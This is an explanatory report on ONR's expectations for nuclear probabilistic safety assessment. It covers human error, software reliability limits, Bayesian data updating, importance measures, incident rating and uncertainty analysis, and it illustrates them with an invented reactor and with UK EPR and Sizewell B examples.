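For a reactor at full power, records of past initiating events may already include those caused by people, so analysts need not model every Type B error separately. During shutdown, when people do much more work on the plant, ONR generally expects explicit analysis of these errors. After an initiating event, operators might misread the situation and switch off a system that the reactor needs, which can do more harm than failing to act.

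ONR expects analysts to do a task analysis before they take an error probability from a table. The analysis sets out what the person has to do, with what information and in how much time. Analysts can observe staff, run simulator exercises and interview operators, and then consider how stress, training, supervision and the working environment would affect performance. Under the SAPs, a safety case can rely on an operator's action as part of a safety measure only if the operator has enough time, adequate information and suitable training. Existing plants also need written procedures. For an unbuilt reactor, many of these things are still assumptions, which the dutyholder has to replace with evidence as the project develops.

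One person's mistake can also make another's more likely. Suppose an operator misses a step with probability 0.01, and a supervisor checking the work misses the error with the same probability. If the two are independent, the error gets through once in 10,000 times. But both people may be misled by the same display or have the same wrong idea of what has happened. If the supervisor therefore misses one in ten of the operator's errors, the error gets through once in 1,000 times. Inspectors check that analysts have looked for such links wherever several human errors appear in one accident sequence. They also check that the model includes failures of the alarms and instruments that operators rely on.

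### Passive cooling

Some passive systems are fairly easy to include in a PSA because operators can generally test them and similar plants provide data on how often they fail. Examples are the control rods that fall into many reactors under gravity, and the tanks, called accumulators, that use gas pressure to push water into the cooling circuit.

Cooling by natural convection is harder to model because the forces driving it are weak. The system could fail to remove enough heat even if all the valves and pipes were intact. Dutyholders can study this on a test rig or with a computer code that calculates temperatures and flows. For example, they might run the code 1,000 times with different amounts of trapped gas, blockage and heat loss. If the fuel overheated in three runs, the estimated failure probability would be 0.003. The accuracy of this estimate would depend on whether the code represented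 weak flows correctly and whether the analysts had chosen realistic ranges for the inputs.

ONR tells inspectors to confirm that the tests or calculations cover the full range of accident conditions in which a passive system has to work. It also points them to a method from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry research body, that starts with a structured search, aided by expert judgement, for ways the system could fail. Inspectors should concentrate on passive systems that are important to the risk or about which the dutyholder makes large claims.

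### Where the data should come from

ONR prefers data from the site itself, followed by data from the same fleet of stations, such as the other AGRs. Next come general nuclear databases, such as the well-known ones from the United States, Sweden and Germany, and then data from other industries, such as oil and gas. Manufacturers' figures come last. A dutyholder who uses them for a component should show that neither plant data nor general data exist for it.

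Data from a preferred source can still be unsuitable. A database might count a broken fuel pump as a failure of the diesel generator, while the PSA models the fuel pump separately. Using the database figure without adjustment would count the same failure twice. Inspectors therefore check that each component has the same boundary in the data and the model. They also check the number of demands or running hours that the analysts divided the failure count by.

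The probability that standby equipment will fail depends on how often staff test it. If a pump develops hidden faults at a constant rate λ and staff test it at intervals of T, the average probability that it has already failed when the plant needs it is about λT/2. With a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, this is 0.0037 for monthly tests and 0.044 for yearly ones. ONR expects the interval in the model to match the plant's actual testing schedule. The test must also be able to reveal the failure in question. Starting a pump, for example, does not show whether the valve downstream will open.

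### Updating general data with plant records

The most relevant data are often the scarcest. Suppose a plant has called on a certain type of pump 200 times without a failure. Dividing failures by demands gives a failure probability of zero, which is not credible. A general database may record thousands of demands, but on pumps of other makes in other plants.

ONR considers it good practice to combine general data with the plant's own records using a justified mathematical technique, such as Bayesian updating. In Bayesian updating, analysts start with a prior distribution for the failure probability, based on the general data, and then revise it using the plant's records.

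A beta distribution is convenient for this. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and after k failures in n demands it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Suppose the general data suggest a failure probability of about 0.01, which the analysts represent as Beta(1, 99). This carries as much weight as one failure in 100 demands. Adding the plant's 200 demands without a failure gives Beta(1, 299), with a mean of:

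1/(1 + 299) = 1/300 ≈ 0.0033

The plant's good record cuts the estimate to a third of the general figure, but not to zero. One pump failure in those 200 demands would have given 2/300, or about 0.0067.

The estimate also depends on the weight of the prior. Beta(10, 990) has the same mean of 0.01 but carries as much weight as ten failures in 1,000 demands. With this prior, the same plant record would give 10/1,200, or about 0.0083. An inspector who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether it comes mainly from the plant or from the database, so the analysts have to explain how they chose and combined their sources. For important components, ONR also expects them to discuss how relevant the data are and how large the statistical uncertainty is.

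### Why redundancy does not cure software faults

These methods suit pumps and valves, which fail often enough to leave records. Software is much harder to deal with. Older British reactors mostly use analogue control equipment, such as the hundreds of relays at each AGR station that help start safety systems after a shutdown. The AGR models represent these relays explicitly. New reactors use digital systems, and operators of older plants are installing them as analogue parts become obsolete.

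Software fails when a particular combination of inputs triggers a mistake in its specification, design or code, not because it wears out. Engineers call this a systematic failure. The program might work correctly for years and then fail every time it meets that combination.

Suppose a protection system has four identical channels and fails only if at least three of them fail. If the hardware of each channel fails independently with probability 10⁻³, the probability of at least three failing is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. But all four channels run the same program. If one demand in 10,000 triggers a hidden fault in that program, and all the channels receive the same inputs, the system fails with probability 10⁻⁴, and adding a fifth identical channel would not reduce that probability.

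Diversity can help, for example when another team writes a different program for a second system. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) goes further for the most important safety functions. If such a function needs diverse systems and one of those systems uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without a computer.

Analysts often assume that every software fault disables all copies of the program at once. The ATLAS Consortium (GRS and Corporate Risk Associates) examined this assumption for ONR in research report ONR-RRR-112 (2023) and found many real cases in which software failed in one channel while the others kept working. ONR accepts the assumption for low-risk systems, or where the design is not yet detailed. Otherwise, it expects a more realistic figure if the dutyholder can justify one.

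Digital equipment can also start an accident. Smart devices, such as sensors with built-in software, may be used throughout a plant. A fault in one model of device could trigger an unwanted action and disable several of the systems that should respond to it. ONR expects the PSA to represent both effects.

### High-confidence and best-estimate reliability

ONR uses two kinds of figure for software reliability. A high-confidence figure is one that the system is very likely to meet, usually with 95% to 99% statistical confidence. ONR requires one when a dutyholder must show that a system is fit for purpose. A best-estimate figure, at 50% confidence, is as likely to be too high as too low, and is usually the right kind for a PSA.

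For high-confidence claims, ONR sets limits according to the importance of the system:

| Class of system | Initially acceptable claim | Limit if the evidence is strong enough |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, for the most important safety functions | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Class 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| Class 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the best claim that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques, given how complex these systems are. It would consider a stronger claim if software engineering improved. Without a robust justification, it limits a claim to about 0.3, which gives the system very little credit. These figures are probabilities of failure per demand or, for systems that run continuously, dangerous failures per year.

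A designer who needs a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ therefore cannot get it from one computer system. A digital system at 10⁻⁴ and a hard-wired one at 10⁻² could provide it together, as long as nothing disables both.

The limit is less strict in a PSA. In particular circumstances, a dutyholder may use a best estimate below 10⁻⁴. ONR advises PSA inspectors to discuss such claims with its control and instrumentation specialists if the system matters to the risk. Analysts have traditionally either left software failures out or entered the high-confidence figures. Leaving them out is optimistic. Using high-confidence figures for software alongside best estimates for everything else makes the software look more important than it is, just as the pessimistic assumption about the diesels did for common cause failure.

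### How many tests a claim needs

Statistical testing can support either kind of figure. Engineers subject the system to a large number of simulated demands and count the failures.

If the true probability of failure is p and the tests are independent, the chance that the system passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have confidence C that the failure probability is no worse than p, the testers need this chance to be no more than 1 − C. A system that was really worse than p would then be unlikely to have passed. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

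n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C)/p

The approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, the results are:

| Confidence | −ln(1 − C) | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 6,931 |
| 95% | 2.996 | 29,957 |
| 99% | 4.605 | 46,052 |

ONR rounds these to 7,000 tests for a best estimate and 46,000 for 99% confidence. At ten minutes each, 46,000 consecutive tests would take about 320 days. Demonstrating 10⁻⁵ at the same confidence would take ten times as many tests and nearly nine years.

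ONR's consultants used the same formula to calculate that a system that had passed 46,052 tests to support a high-confidence claim of 10⁻⁴ would have a best-estimate failure probability of 0.693/46,052, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. A PSA that used the high-confidence figure would therefore overstate the contribution of this system's failures by a factor of nearly seven.

A figure at 50% confidence is close to a median, while analysts normally enter means for other components. If they started with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which favours no failure probability over another, the Bayesian mean after 6,931 tests without a failure would be 1/6,933, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The difference between the two figures is small compared with the other uncertainties about software, but it means that "best estimate" can refer to more than one number.

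### Why testing alone is not enough

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real demands. ONR expects engineers to select tests at random, in proportion to how often each kind of demand would occur in operation, and to return the system to the same state before every test. The method does not apply to systems that run continuously. If a test reveals a fault, the engineers must fix the program and test the new version.

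Choosing realistic demands requires separate analysis. In research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), American and Korean laboratories tested a digital control system from a research reactor. They used accident sequences from the reactor's PRA to define the conditions under which the system would have to act.

Some specialists reject statistical predictions of software failure altogether. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that engineers apply methods for predicting random hardware failures to software, with little challenge from academics. The usual defence is that the demands on a program are random even though the program is not. If a fault affects one in every 10,000 demands, the program will fail with probability 10⁻⁴ on each random demand. This defence is reasonable where engineers know what demands the system will face,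 but it is weaker for rare accidents, because engineers have to predict conditions that the plant has never experienced.

Testing against a specification also cannot show that the specification is right, because a system built to mistaken requirements could pass 46,000 tests based on them. Aviation specialists told ONR's consultants in 2022 that they knew of no certified jet airliner destroyed since 1992 because its software had failed to meet its requirements. But in some accidents, including those of the Boeing 737 Max, the software met its requirements and the requirements were unsafe.

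ONR therefore asks for two kinds of evidence. The first, production excellence, concerns how the developers specified, wrote, checked and tested the system. The second is independent confidence-building measures, in which people outside the supplier's organisation examine the finished product. They might analyse the source code without running it, review the design or carry out statistical tests. If they find many faults, ONR expects the dutyholder to correct them, re-examine the whole production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

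Other regulators take a similar view. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of regulators and technical organisations from nine countries, explains that assessors cannot rely only on verifying and testing the finished code, and calls for evidence about the product, the development process and staff competence. The task force, which includes ONR, considers that its positions also apply to artificial intelligence proposed for nuclear power plants.

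### Estimating software reliability without an established method

None of this evidence is easy to convert into a best-estimate probability. The ATLAS Consortium reviewed 52 documents from nuclear and other high-risk industries, held workshops with industry experts and ONR inspectors, and found no accepted method for producing such an estimate. Most industries relied on standards that link a required level of reliability to a set of development practices. In aviation, analysts left software failures out of the final risk figures. NASA combined test results with experience of similar software using a Bayesian method, but the consortium thought this approach was complex and specific to spacecraft.

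ONR concluded that no method was well enough established to count as good practice. The NRC has also reported that there is no universally agreed way to quantify the reliability of digital systems for use in its decisions. ONR still expects dutyholders to include software failures in the PSA, and to put the most effort into those that contribute most to the risk.

Dutyholders often start with the high-confidence figure and argue for a lower one. Successful arguments have typically reduced the failure probability by a factor of ten, often by citing the same software's record at other facilities. This record needs careful interpretation, because a program that has worked well in one plant may receive a combination of inputs in another that it has never processed. The tenfold reduction makes the model less pessimistic, but it is not a measured value, and nobody can show that the new figure is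 the most realistic one.

How analysts divide up a digital system also affects the result. The Hinkley Point C model, which the consortium considered the most advanced in Britain, represents sensors, processors, shared software platforms and other parts separately, so it shows which failures affect several safety functions. But if analysts split a system with a claimed failure probability of 10⁻³ into ten essential parts and gave each part that same probability, the model would put the system's failure probability at about 10⁻², ten times the claim. They have to divide the overall figure among the parts instead.

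ONR's control and instrumentation inspectors supported more realistic figures in PSAs but worried that these could become a "back door" for weaker systems, because a dutyholder might use a favourable best estimate in the PSA and then present it as proof that the system was good enough. At the workshop, inspectors from both disciplines agreed that it would help to include both best-estimate and high-confidence figures in the model. Dutyholders could then use the best estimates for the main risk results and the high-confidence figures to check how much the plant relied on the software.

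## Using the results to find weak points in a design

Designers need to know which equipment, human actions and faults contribute most to the total frequency from a PSA, because they cannot decide what to change from the total alone. ONR expects dutyholders to start using the model to identify these contributors as early in the design process as possible.

### What deterministic analysis can miss

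Design basis analysis examines one initiating fault at a time. Under the SAPs, analysts assume the fault happens while the plant is in the worst condition its operating rules permit. They add a single failure in the safety measures and check that the remaining equipment copes. They do not assume equipment outside the main safety systems will work. For high-hazard facilities, they typically ignore sequences rarer than about 10⁻⁷ a year. A plant that passes has robust protection against each fault, but the analysis does not add up the risk from different faults or rank the equipment that protects against them.

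Suppose the operators of the invented reactor never maintain either of its two diesel generators while the reactor is running. After a loss of off-site power, the assumed single failure would disable one diesel, and the plant would pass the test because the other is enough. The test would not reveal that shared failures of the diesels account for nearly three quarters of the fuel damage frequency.

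Shared support systems can cause similar problems. In the UK EPR, the reactor design under construction at Hinkley Point C, a chain of two water systems cools many of the safety pumps and helps protect the seals on the main reactor coolant pumps. If the whole chain fails, the seals may leak, and some of the pumps that would replace the lost coolant cannot keep running. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the design's pre-construction safety report, estimated a core damage frequency of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year, excluding earthquakes. Faults in this cooling chain contributed about 17% of that frequency, more than any other group of initiating events.

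### Measuring importance

PSA software can rank the events in a model by their effect on the result. ONR's guide on the use of PSA describes several measures, including these three:

- **Fussell-Vesely importance (FV)** is the share of the total risk that comes from minimal cutsets containing the event.
- **Risk increase factor (RIF)** is the total risk if the event were certain to happen, divided by the normal total.
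- **Risk decrease factor (RDF)** is the normal total divided by the total risk if the event could never happen.

Suppose an event has probability p. The cutsets that contain it contribute ap to the total risk R, and all the others contribute b, so R = ap + b. The three measures are then:

FV = ap/R

RIF = (a + b)/R = 1 + FV × (1/p − 1)

RDF = R/b = 1/(1 − FV)

For the invented reactor, they give:

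| Event | Probability | FV | RIF | RDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared failure of both diesels | 0.001 | 0.73 | 735 | 3.8 |
| Independent failure of one diesel | 0.019 | 0.27 | 14.7 | 1.4 |
| Failure of the backup | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | No limit |

The diesel's RIF is 14.7 because, if one diesel never works, the plant loses both whenever the other fails, which raises the probability of losing both from 0.001361 to 0.02. The backup has an FV of 1 because its failure is part of both cutsets, and its RDF is infinite because a perfect backup would reduce the calculated risk to zero. The FV values add up to more than 1 because each cutset contains several events.

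A high FV can show where better reliability would be most valuable. A high RIF can identify equipment that is already reliable but whose failure would be very serious. RDF seldom adds anything because it always ranks events in the same order as FV.

Two operator actions in the UK EPR analysis had very different scores. If certain injection pumps fail after a small pipe break, operators have 30 minutes to start a rapid cooldown. EDF and AREVA estimated a 4.3% chance that they would fail to do so. This failure had an FV of 14.2%, the highest of any operator action after an accident, but a RIF of only 4.2. Operators may also need to connect or refill the emergency feedwater tanks. The estimated probability of failure was only 10⁻⁴, so the FV was 1.9%. However, the RIF was 190 because the plant can need this action even when all four feedwater trains are working.

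Making the cooldown easier or automatic could therefore reduce the risk noticeably. For the tanks, it is more important to make sure that operators are as reliable as the model assumes. ONR tells inspectors to check that training staff know which actions matter most to the risk and that operating procedures highlight them.

### Balance and the one-tenth prompts

ONR wants balanced designs, in which no single class of accident or plant feature dominates the risk. The 2014 SAPs suggest a threshold of one tenth in two places, but define it differently in each.

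Under paragraph 646, PSA should help designers avoid any class of accident, or any feature, that contributes about a tenth or more of the plant's own total risk. A class might be "electrical faults" or "reactivity faults". ONR's guide explains that the fraction is an example and not a requirement. A strict limit of a tenth would be almost impossible to meet, because ONR expects a typical facility to have about ten classes of accident. The average share is then about a tenth, and at least one class must exceed the average unless all are equal.

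In the UK EPR analysis, six groups exceeded a tenth of the core damage frequency:

| Group of initiating events | Share |
|---|---|
| Loss of the cooling chain | 17% |
| Loss of reactor coolant | 15% |
| Loss of off-site power | 15% |
| Internal hazards, mainly fire | 14% |
| Other disturbances in the primary circuit | 12% |
| External hazards that cut off the main source of cooling water | 11% |

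EDF and AREVA still concluded that there were no significant outliers, because it took more than 11,000 minimal cutsets to account for 95% of the total. EDF's *Sub-chapter 15.1*, another part of the safety report, credits probabilistic studies with helping to produce a well-balanced design.

The result depends partly on how analysts define the groups. Disturbances in the primary circuit together contribute more than 10%, but the largest single type, dilution of the boron that helps control the nuclear reaction, contributes only 4.7%. The result also depends on which outcome analysts measure, and a designer who looked only at core damage would overlook the spent fuel pool. Fuel damage in the pool had an estimated frequency of 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ a year, less than half a percent of the core damage frequency. But when EDF and AREVA multiplied the frequency of each release by the amount of radioactive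 caesium-137 in it, the pool accounted for about 86% of the total.

Under paragraph 749, inspectors compare each class of accident with ONR's risk levels, which set a frequency for each band of radiation dose, in millisieverts (mSv), to a person off the site. They look for any class that contributes more than about a tenth of the BSL in a band. For doses above 1,000 mSv, the BSL is 10⁻⁴ a year, so the threshold is about 10⁻⁵ a year.

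Two invented plants illustrate the difference for accidents in this band:

| | New plant | Old plant |
|---|---|---|
| Total frequency per year | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Frequency of the largest class | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Largest class as a share of the total | 60% | 40% |
| Largest class as a share of the BSL | 0.06% | 20% |

The new plant is less balanced, but its risk is 500 times lower. Only the old plant exceeds a tenth of the BSL. ONR considers comparison with this threshold most relevant to older facilities and tells inspectors to pay extra attention where a class exceeds it, since the risk may not be well controlled. The threshold is not a requirement either, because it appears in guidance and the BSLs for accident risk are not legally binding.

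The 2026 draft keeps the comparison with total risk, but a disproportionate contribution (about a tenth or more) "should be identified, understood and justified". ONR's 2024 guide already gives inspectors similar instructions for designs that look unbalanced. The draft's section on off-site dose bands has no equivalent of paragraph 749.

### Changes at British plants

ONR gives an anonymised example of a facility that changed its operating mode as it approached the end of its life. The new mode put more demand on several systems, including the cranes that handle fuel. The dutyholder adapted its PSA to represent this extra demand and found that some of the cranes now presented a relatively high risk. It compared this risk with the time and cost of improvements, concluded that the risk was not ALARP, and proposed changes to the cranes. Once these were in place, it could argue that the risk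 was ALARP.

At Sizewell B, the PSA led to a change in procedures. The designers had set a target of less than 10⁻⁶ a year for uncontrolled releases, defined as those causing doses above 100 mSv at the site fence. The full PSA, produced in 1992 before the station started operating, estimated a frequency above this target. *A History and Proposed Development of the Sizewell B Level 2 PSA* (Hudson, 2024) describes how analysts then examined the benefit of adding water to the containment after core damage.

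In one representative accident, the station lost all electrical power and had no working containment sprays or fan coolers. Without added water, the containment eventually failed in 79% of cases and leaked more than it should in the other 21%. With a 90% chance of adding water within 24 hours, the containment would stay intact in 89% of cases. The containment's fire sprays could supply the water, so the station added their use to its operating instructions.

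The analysts also considered a filtered vent, which would relieve pressure in the containment while trapping some of the radioactive material. They estimated the effect of each measure on the frequency of accidents causing more than 100 fatal cancers:

| Measure | Frequency per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | – |
| Filtered vent | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 30% |
| Fire sprays | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 49% |

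The sprays would also deal with the accidents in which the vent could help, so the vent would have added little benefit, and the station rejected it on cost-benefit grounds. This conclusion depended on staff being able to keep adding water until they restored cooling. The Level 2 model also relied on about 1,000 probabilities that analysts had assigned using a scale from "extremely unlikely" (10⁻⁴) to "extremely likely" (0.9999), so the percentages are less precise than they look. EDF Energy is now developing a filtered vent for Sizewell B, following more recent operating experience in the industry.

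Designers of new reactors also use PSA in this way. In ONR's *BWRX-300 GDA* report on a small boiling water reactor, the inspector concluded that PSA had informed the design, although the modelling of human error and control systems was not yet mature.

### Equipment classes

The class of a piece of safety equipment affects the standards for building and maintaining it. Designers assign classes mainly by deterministic methods, but ONR suggests checking them against PSA results. A PSA should include all the systems that staff would realistically use after a fault, even those with a low class or none, so it may show that one of these matters a great deal.

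If the designers of the invented reactor had treated the backup as ordinary industrial equipment because the two diesels already met the deterministic rules, its FV of 1 would be a good reason to reconsider. A higher class could mean better installation, testing and maintenance, and if this halved the backup's failure probability, it would also halve the risk.

PSA results can also suggest that a class is too high. If a Class 1 system appears to matter little, an inspector may want to confirm that the dutyholder is putting its effort in the right place. A low FV is weak evidence by itself, since the system's contribution to risk may be low only because staff maintain it to Class 1 standards. Analysts can check by making the system ten times less reliable in the model, or removing it, and seeing how much the risk rises.

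### Maintenance and testing

ONR asks whether the time and money a dutyholder spends on each system match its importance. For example, a dutyholder might propose testing less important equipment less often. In most models, the equipment's average failure probability rises in proportion to the time between tests.

Inspectors consider such changes together, because several small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose longer intervals between tests raised the independent failure probability of a diesel in the invented reactor from 0.019 to 0.038.

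| Change | Probability of losing both diesels | Increase in fuel damage frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Test one diesel less often | 0.001722 | 27% |
| Test both less often | 0.002444 | 80% |
| Test both less often, and shared failures also double | 0.003444 | 153% |

If a dutyholder assessed the two diesels separately against the original model, it would find a 27% increase each time and miss most of the combined effect. ONR warns against this "salami-slicing" and asks whether the dutyholder has considered the effect on common cause failures.

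More frequent testing can also do harm. Repeated starts and stops may affect a machine, and staff can introduce faults during maintenance. The usual model leaves out failures that happen only when equipment starts, however recently staff tested it. Maintenance also takes equipment out of service. In the UK EPR analysis, including planned maintenance raised the core damage frequency by about 9%, from 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Dutyholders also have to consider legal requirements and manufacturers' recommendations, though ONR notes that commercial interests may influence those recommendations.

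### Rating incidents

Dutyholders report nuclear safety incidents to ONR, whose PSA team checks whether the model covers the equipment or faults involved. The team then analyses incidents that removed or weakened protection, or that shut down a reactor while safety systems were unavailable. Analysts change the model to match what happened, run it again and place the result in one of four categories:

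| Safety significance | Core damage: probability given the incident, or increase in probability | Off-site release above 1,000 mSv: probability given the incident, or increase in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| High | Above 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ |
| Moderate | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Low | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ |

The repeated grid failures described earlier fell into the high category.

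Suppose staff at the invented reactor discovered that one diesel had been unable to start for 30 days. During that time, the fuel damage frequency was 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴ a year, compared with the usual 6.8 × 10⁻⁶. The extra probability of fuel damage over the 30 days was:

(10⁻⁴ − 6.8 × 10⁻⁶) × 30/365 ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁶

This incident would be of minor significance. If the plant had lost off-site power during those 30 days, the probability of fuel damage would have been 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002, putting the incident well into the high category even if the other diesel had worked. The rating measures how close the plant came to an accident, so two incidents with the same faulty diesel can have very different ratings.

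Inspectors use the ratings to spot trends and decide how closely to follow up an incident. The PSA team also produces a short summary, "PSA on a page", for each operating nuclear power station. It lists the initiating events, common cause failures, operator actions and accident sequences that matter most. Inspectors can use it to choose which systems to examine on a site visit.

### False weak points

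Rankings can mislead if analysts have modelled some parts of the plant in more detail, or more pessimistically, than others. ONR notes that an earthquake model may be more conservative than the model of internal faults, and that analysts often represent control systems more simply than mechanical ones. In the UK EPR analysis, the seals on the reactor coolant pumps had the highest FV of any component. EDF and AREVA attributed this to the relatively high failure probability they had assumed. It would make sense to look for better evidence of how often the seals fail before redesigning them.

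EDF and AREVA also introduced an artificial asymmetry by assuming that every break in the primary circuit happened on train 4, one of four parallel sets of safety equipment. When they ranked components by RIF, the electrical busbar for train 4 came second and one of the train's heat exchangers came third. These high rankings may partly reflect the assumption about where breaks happen, although the busbar also supplies a standby pump with another role. The Hinkley Point C model, which replaced the GDA model, is fully symmetric.

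A ranking can also make equipment look less important than it is. EDF and AREVA attributed 10.6% of the core damage frequency to support systems such as cooling and electrical supplies, but warned that this was an underestimate. A failure of the cooling chain can start an accident as well as disable the equipment that should respond, and the 10.6% left out accidents that start this way.

Limits built into the model can hide the benefit of an improvement. For example, if analysts cap the reliability of a control system according to its class, a better system may not change the calculated risk. ONR tells dutyholders not to reject the improvement because of such a result.

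## How inspectors treat uncertainty and sensitivity

The invented reactor's fuel damage frequency of 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year depends on four uncertain inputs, and a real PSA has thousands. Inspectors want to know how wrong the result could be and whether the dutyholder's conclusions would still hold despite the error. ONR expects dutyholders to identify the sources of uncertainty, choose a suitable method for each, and explain to specialists and non-specialists which ones matter most.

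Specialists usually distinguish three kinds of uncertainty:

| Kind | What could be wrong | Example for the invented reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The value of an input | Each diesel fails with probability 0.04, not 0.02 |
| Modelling | The way the model represents the plant | One diesel cannot supply enough power in every accident |
| Completeness | Something the model leaves out | A flood can reach both the diesels and the backup |

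### Propagating uncertain inputs

Parameter uncertainty is the easiest type to calculate. Analysts give each input a probability distribution. PSA software then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value at random from each distribution, calculates the accident frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution of accident frequencies, with a mean and percentiles.

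Failure probabilities can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. They describe its width with an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. ONR asks inspectors to check that analysts have assigned these factors systematically and can justify them.

Suppose the error factor is 10. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

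σ = ln(10)/1.645 ≈ 1.40

For a lognormal distribution, the mean is larger than the median by a factor of:

exp(σ²/2) ≈ 2.7

A few very large values raise the mean above the median. In this case, about three quarters of the distribution lies below the mean. An analyst who entered the median as the "best estimate" would understate the mean failure probability by nearly two thirds.

The uncertainty has a further effect when a cutset contains two identical components. Suppose two valves of the same type fail independently of each other, but nobody is sure how reliable that type of valve is. If it is worse than the analysts think, both valves are worse. The simulation therefore has to use the same randomly drawn value, X, for both, and the probability that both fail is X². The mean of X² is larger than the square of the mean of X by a factor of:

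exp(2σ²)/exp(σ²) = exp(σ²) ≈ 7.1

If each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.001, the mean probability that both fail is 7.1 × 10⁻⁶, not the 1 × 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the means. The difference arises because the analysts' uncertainty about the failure probability applies to both valves. This effect is separate from common cause failure, in which a shared event disables both valves.

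The effect depends strongly on the error factor:

| Error factor | Mean divided by median | Mean of the product divided by the square of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 72 |

ONR therefore expects dutyholders to compare any numerical criteria with the mean from the simulation, not with the figure they get by putting the mean of each input into the cutsets. The difference is modest in the invented reactor, where an error factor of 3 for the diesels' independent failures raises the mean fuel damage frequency by 15%, from 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The increase would be larger if shared failures did not account for most of the risk.

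### Chance and ignorance

Some probabilities in a PSA describe events that vary by chance, such as whether a pump starts on a particular day. Others describe analysts' uncertainty about a fact. For example, the containment of a given reactor either can or cannot withstand a certain pressure, so a probability of 0.1 that it will fail at that pressure may mean only that the analysts are 90% sure it is strong enough.

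This distinction matters most in Level 2 analysis. Suppose the invented reactor's containment has a 0.1 probability of failing after fuel damage. If this represents random differences between accidents, every run of the simulation should give a release frequency of about a tenth of the fuel damage frequency, or 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If it represents not knowing how strong the building is, one run in ten should give 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year and the rest should give zero. The mean is the same, but in the second case the containment has a one in ten chance of offering no protection in any of these accidents. ONR expects analysts to keep the two types of probability apart and to use this all-or-nothing sampling where appropriate.

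### What the simulation leaves out

A Monte Carlo simulation varies the numbers in a model but not its structure. ONR therefore warns inspectors that the calculated spread is only one contribution to the total uncertainty. Its guide lists others from WENRA's *PSA Explanatory Note* (2007), published by a working group of western European nuclear regulators. These contributions include the way analysts group initiating events, their choice of scenarios for the supporting calculations, limited knowledge of the physical processes in an accident, and the modelling of human actions. Software reliability also contributes, as does the reliability of equipment in conditions harsher than those it is qualified for.

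Suppose an unnoticed flood route would disable both diesels and the backup in one of every 5,000 losses of off-site power. This would add 0.05 × 0.0002, or 10⁻⁵ a year, to the fuel damage frequency and bring it to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, about two and a half times the original figure. More simulation runs would not reveal this, because the flood is not in the model. A narrow distribution can therefore mean either that the analysts have good data or that they have left out the most uncertain parts of the problem.

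ONR expects the PSA's owner to systematically record the uncertainties in each part of the work, including those that nobody can quantify. It also points out that a PSA often exposes uncertainties that deterministic assumptions would hide. An engineer who assumes that operators will act within 30 minutes faces the same uncertainty about their behaviour as a PSA analyst, but does not have to quantify it.

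### Sensitivity studies

Analysts can examine modelling uncertainty by changing an assumption and rerunning the model. Principle AV.6 of the SAPs calls for studies of how sensitive the analysis and its conclusions are to the assumptions, data and methods of calculation. If the results are sensitive to modelling assumptions, ONR expects supporting analysis using independent methods and, where relevant, different computer codes.

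Importance measures can help analysts choose what to vary. ONR also describes a simple pair of tests in which each event in turn becomes ten times more likely and then ten times less likely. For the invented reactor, where the normal result is 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, they give:

| Event | Ten times more likely | Ten times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of off-site power | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
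| Shared failure of both diesels | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Independent failure of one diesel | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Failure of the backup | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

If one diesel's independent failures are ten times more likely than the analysts think, the risk more than triples. If they are ten times less likely, the risk falls by only a quarter, because the shared failures remain.

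A factor of ten is arbitrary, so a more useful study varies an input over the range that the evidence allows. Suppose the analysts assumed that 5% of each diesel's failures would stop both machines, but data from other plants support anything from 1% to 10%:

| Share of failures that stop both diesels | Both diesels fail | Fuel damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002 + 0.0198² = 0.000592 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
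| 5% | 0.001 + 0.019² = 0.001361 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 0.002 + 0.018² = 0.002324 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

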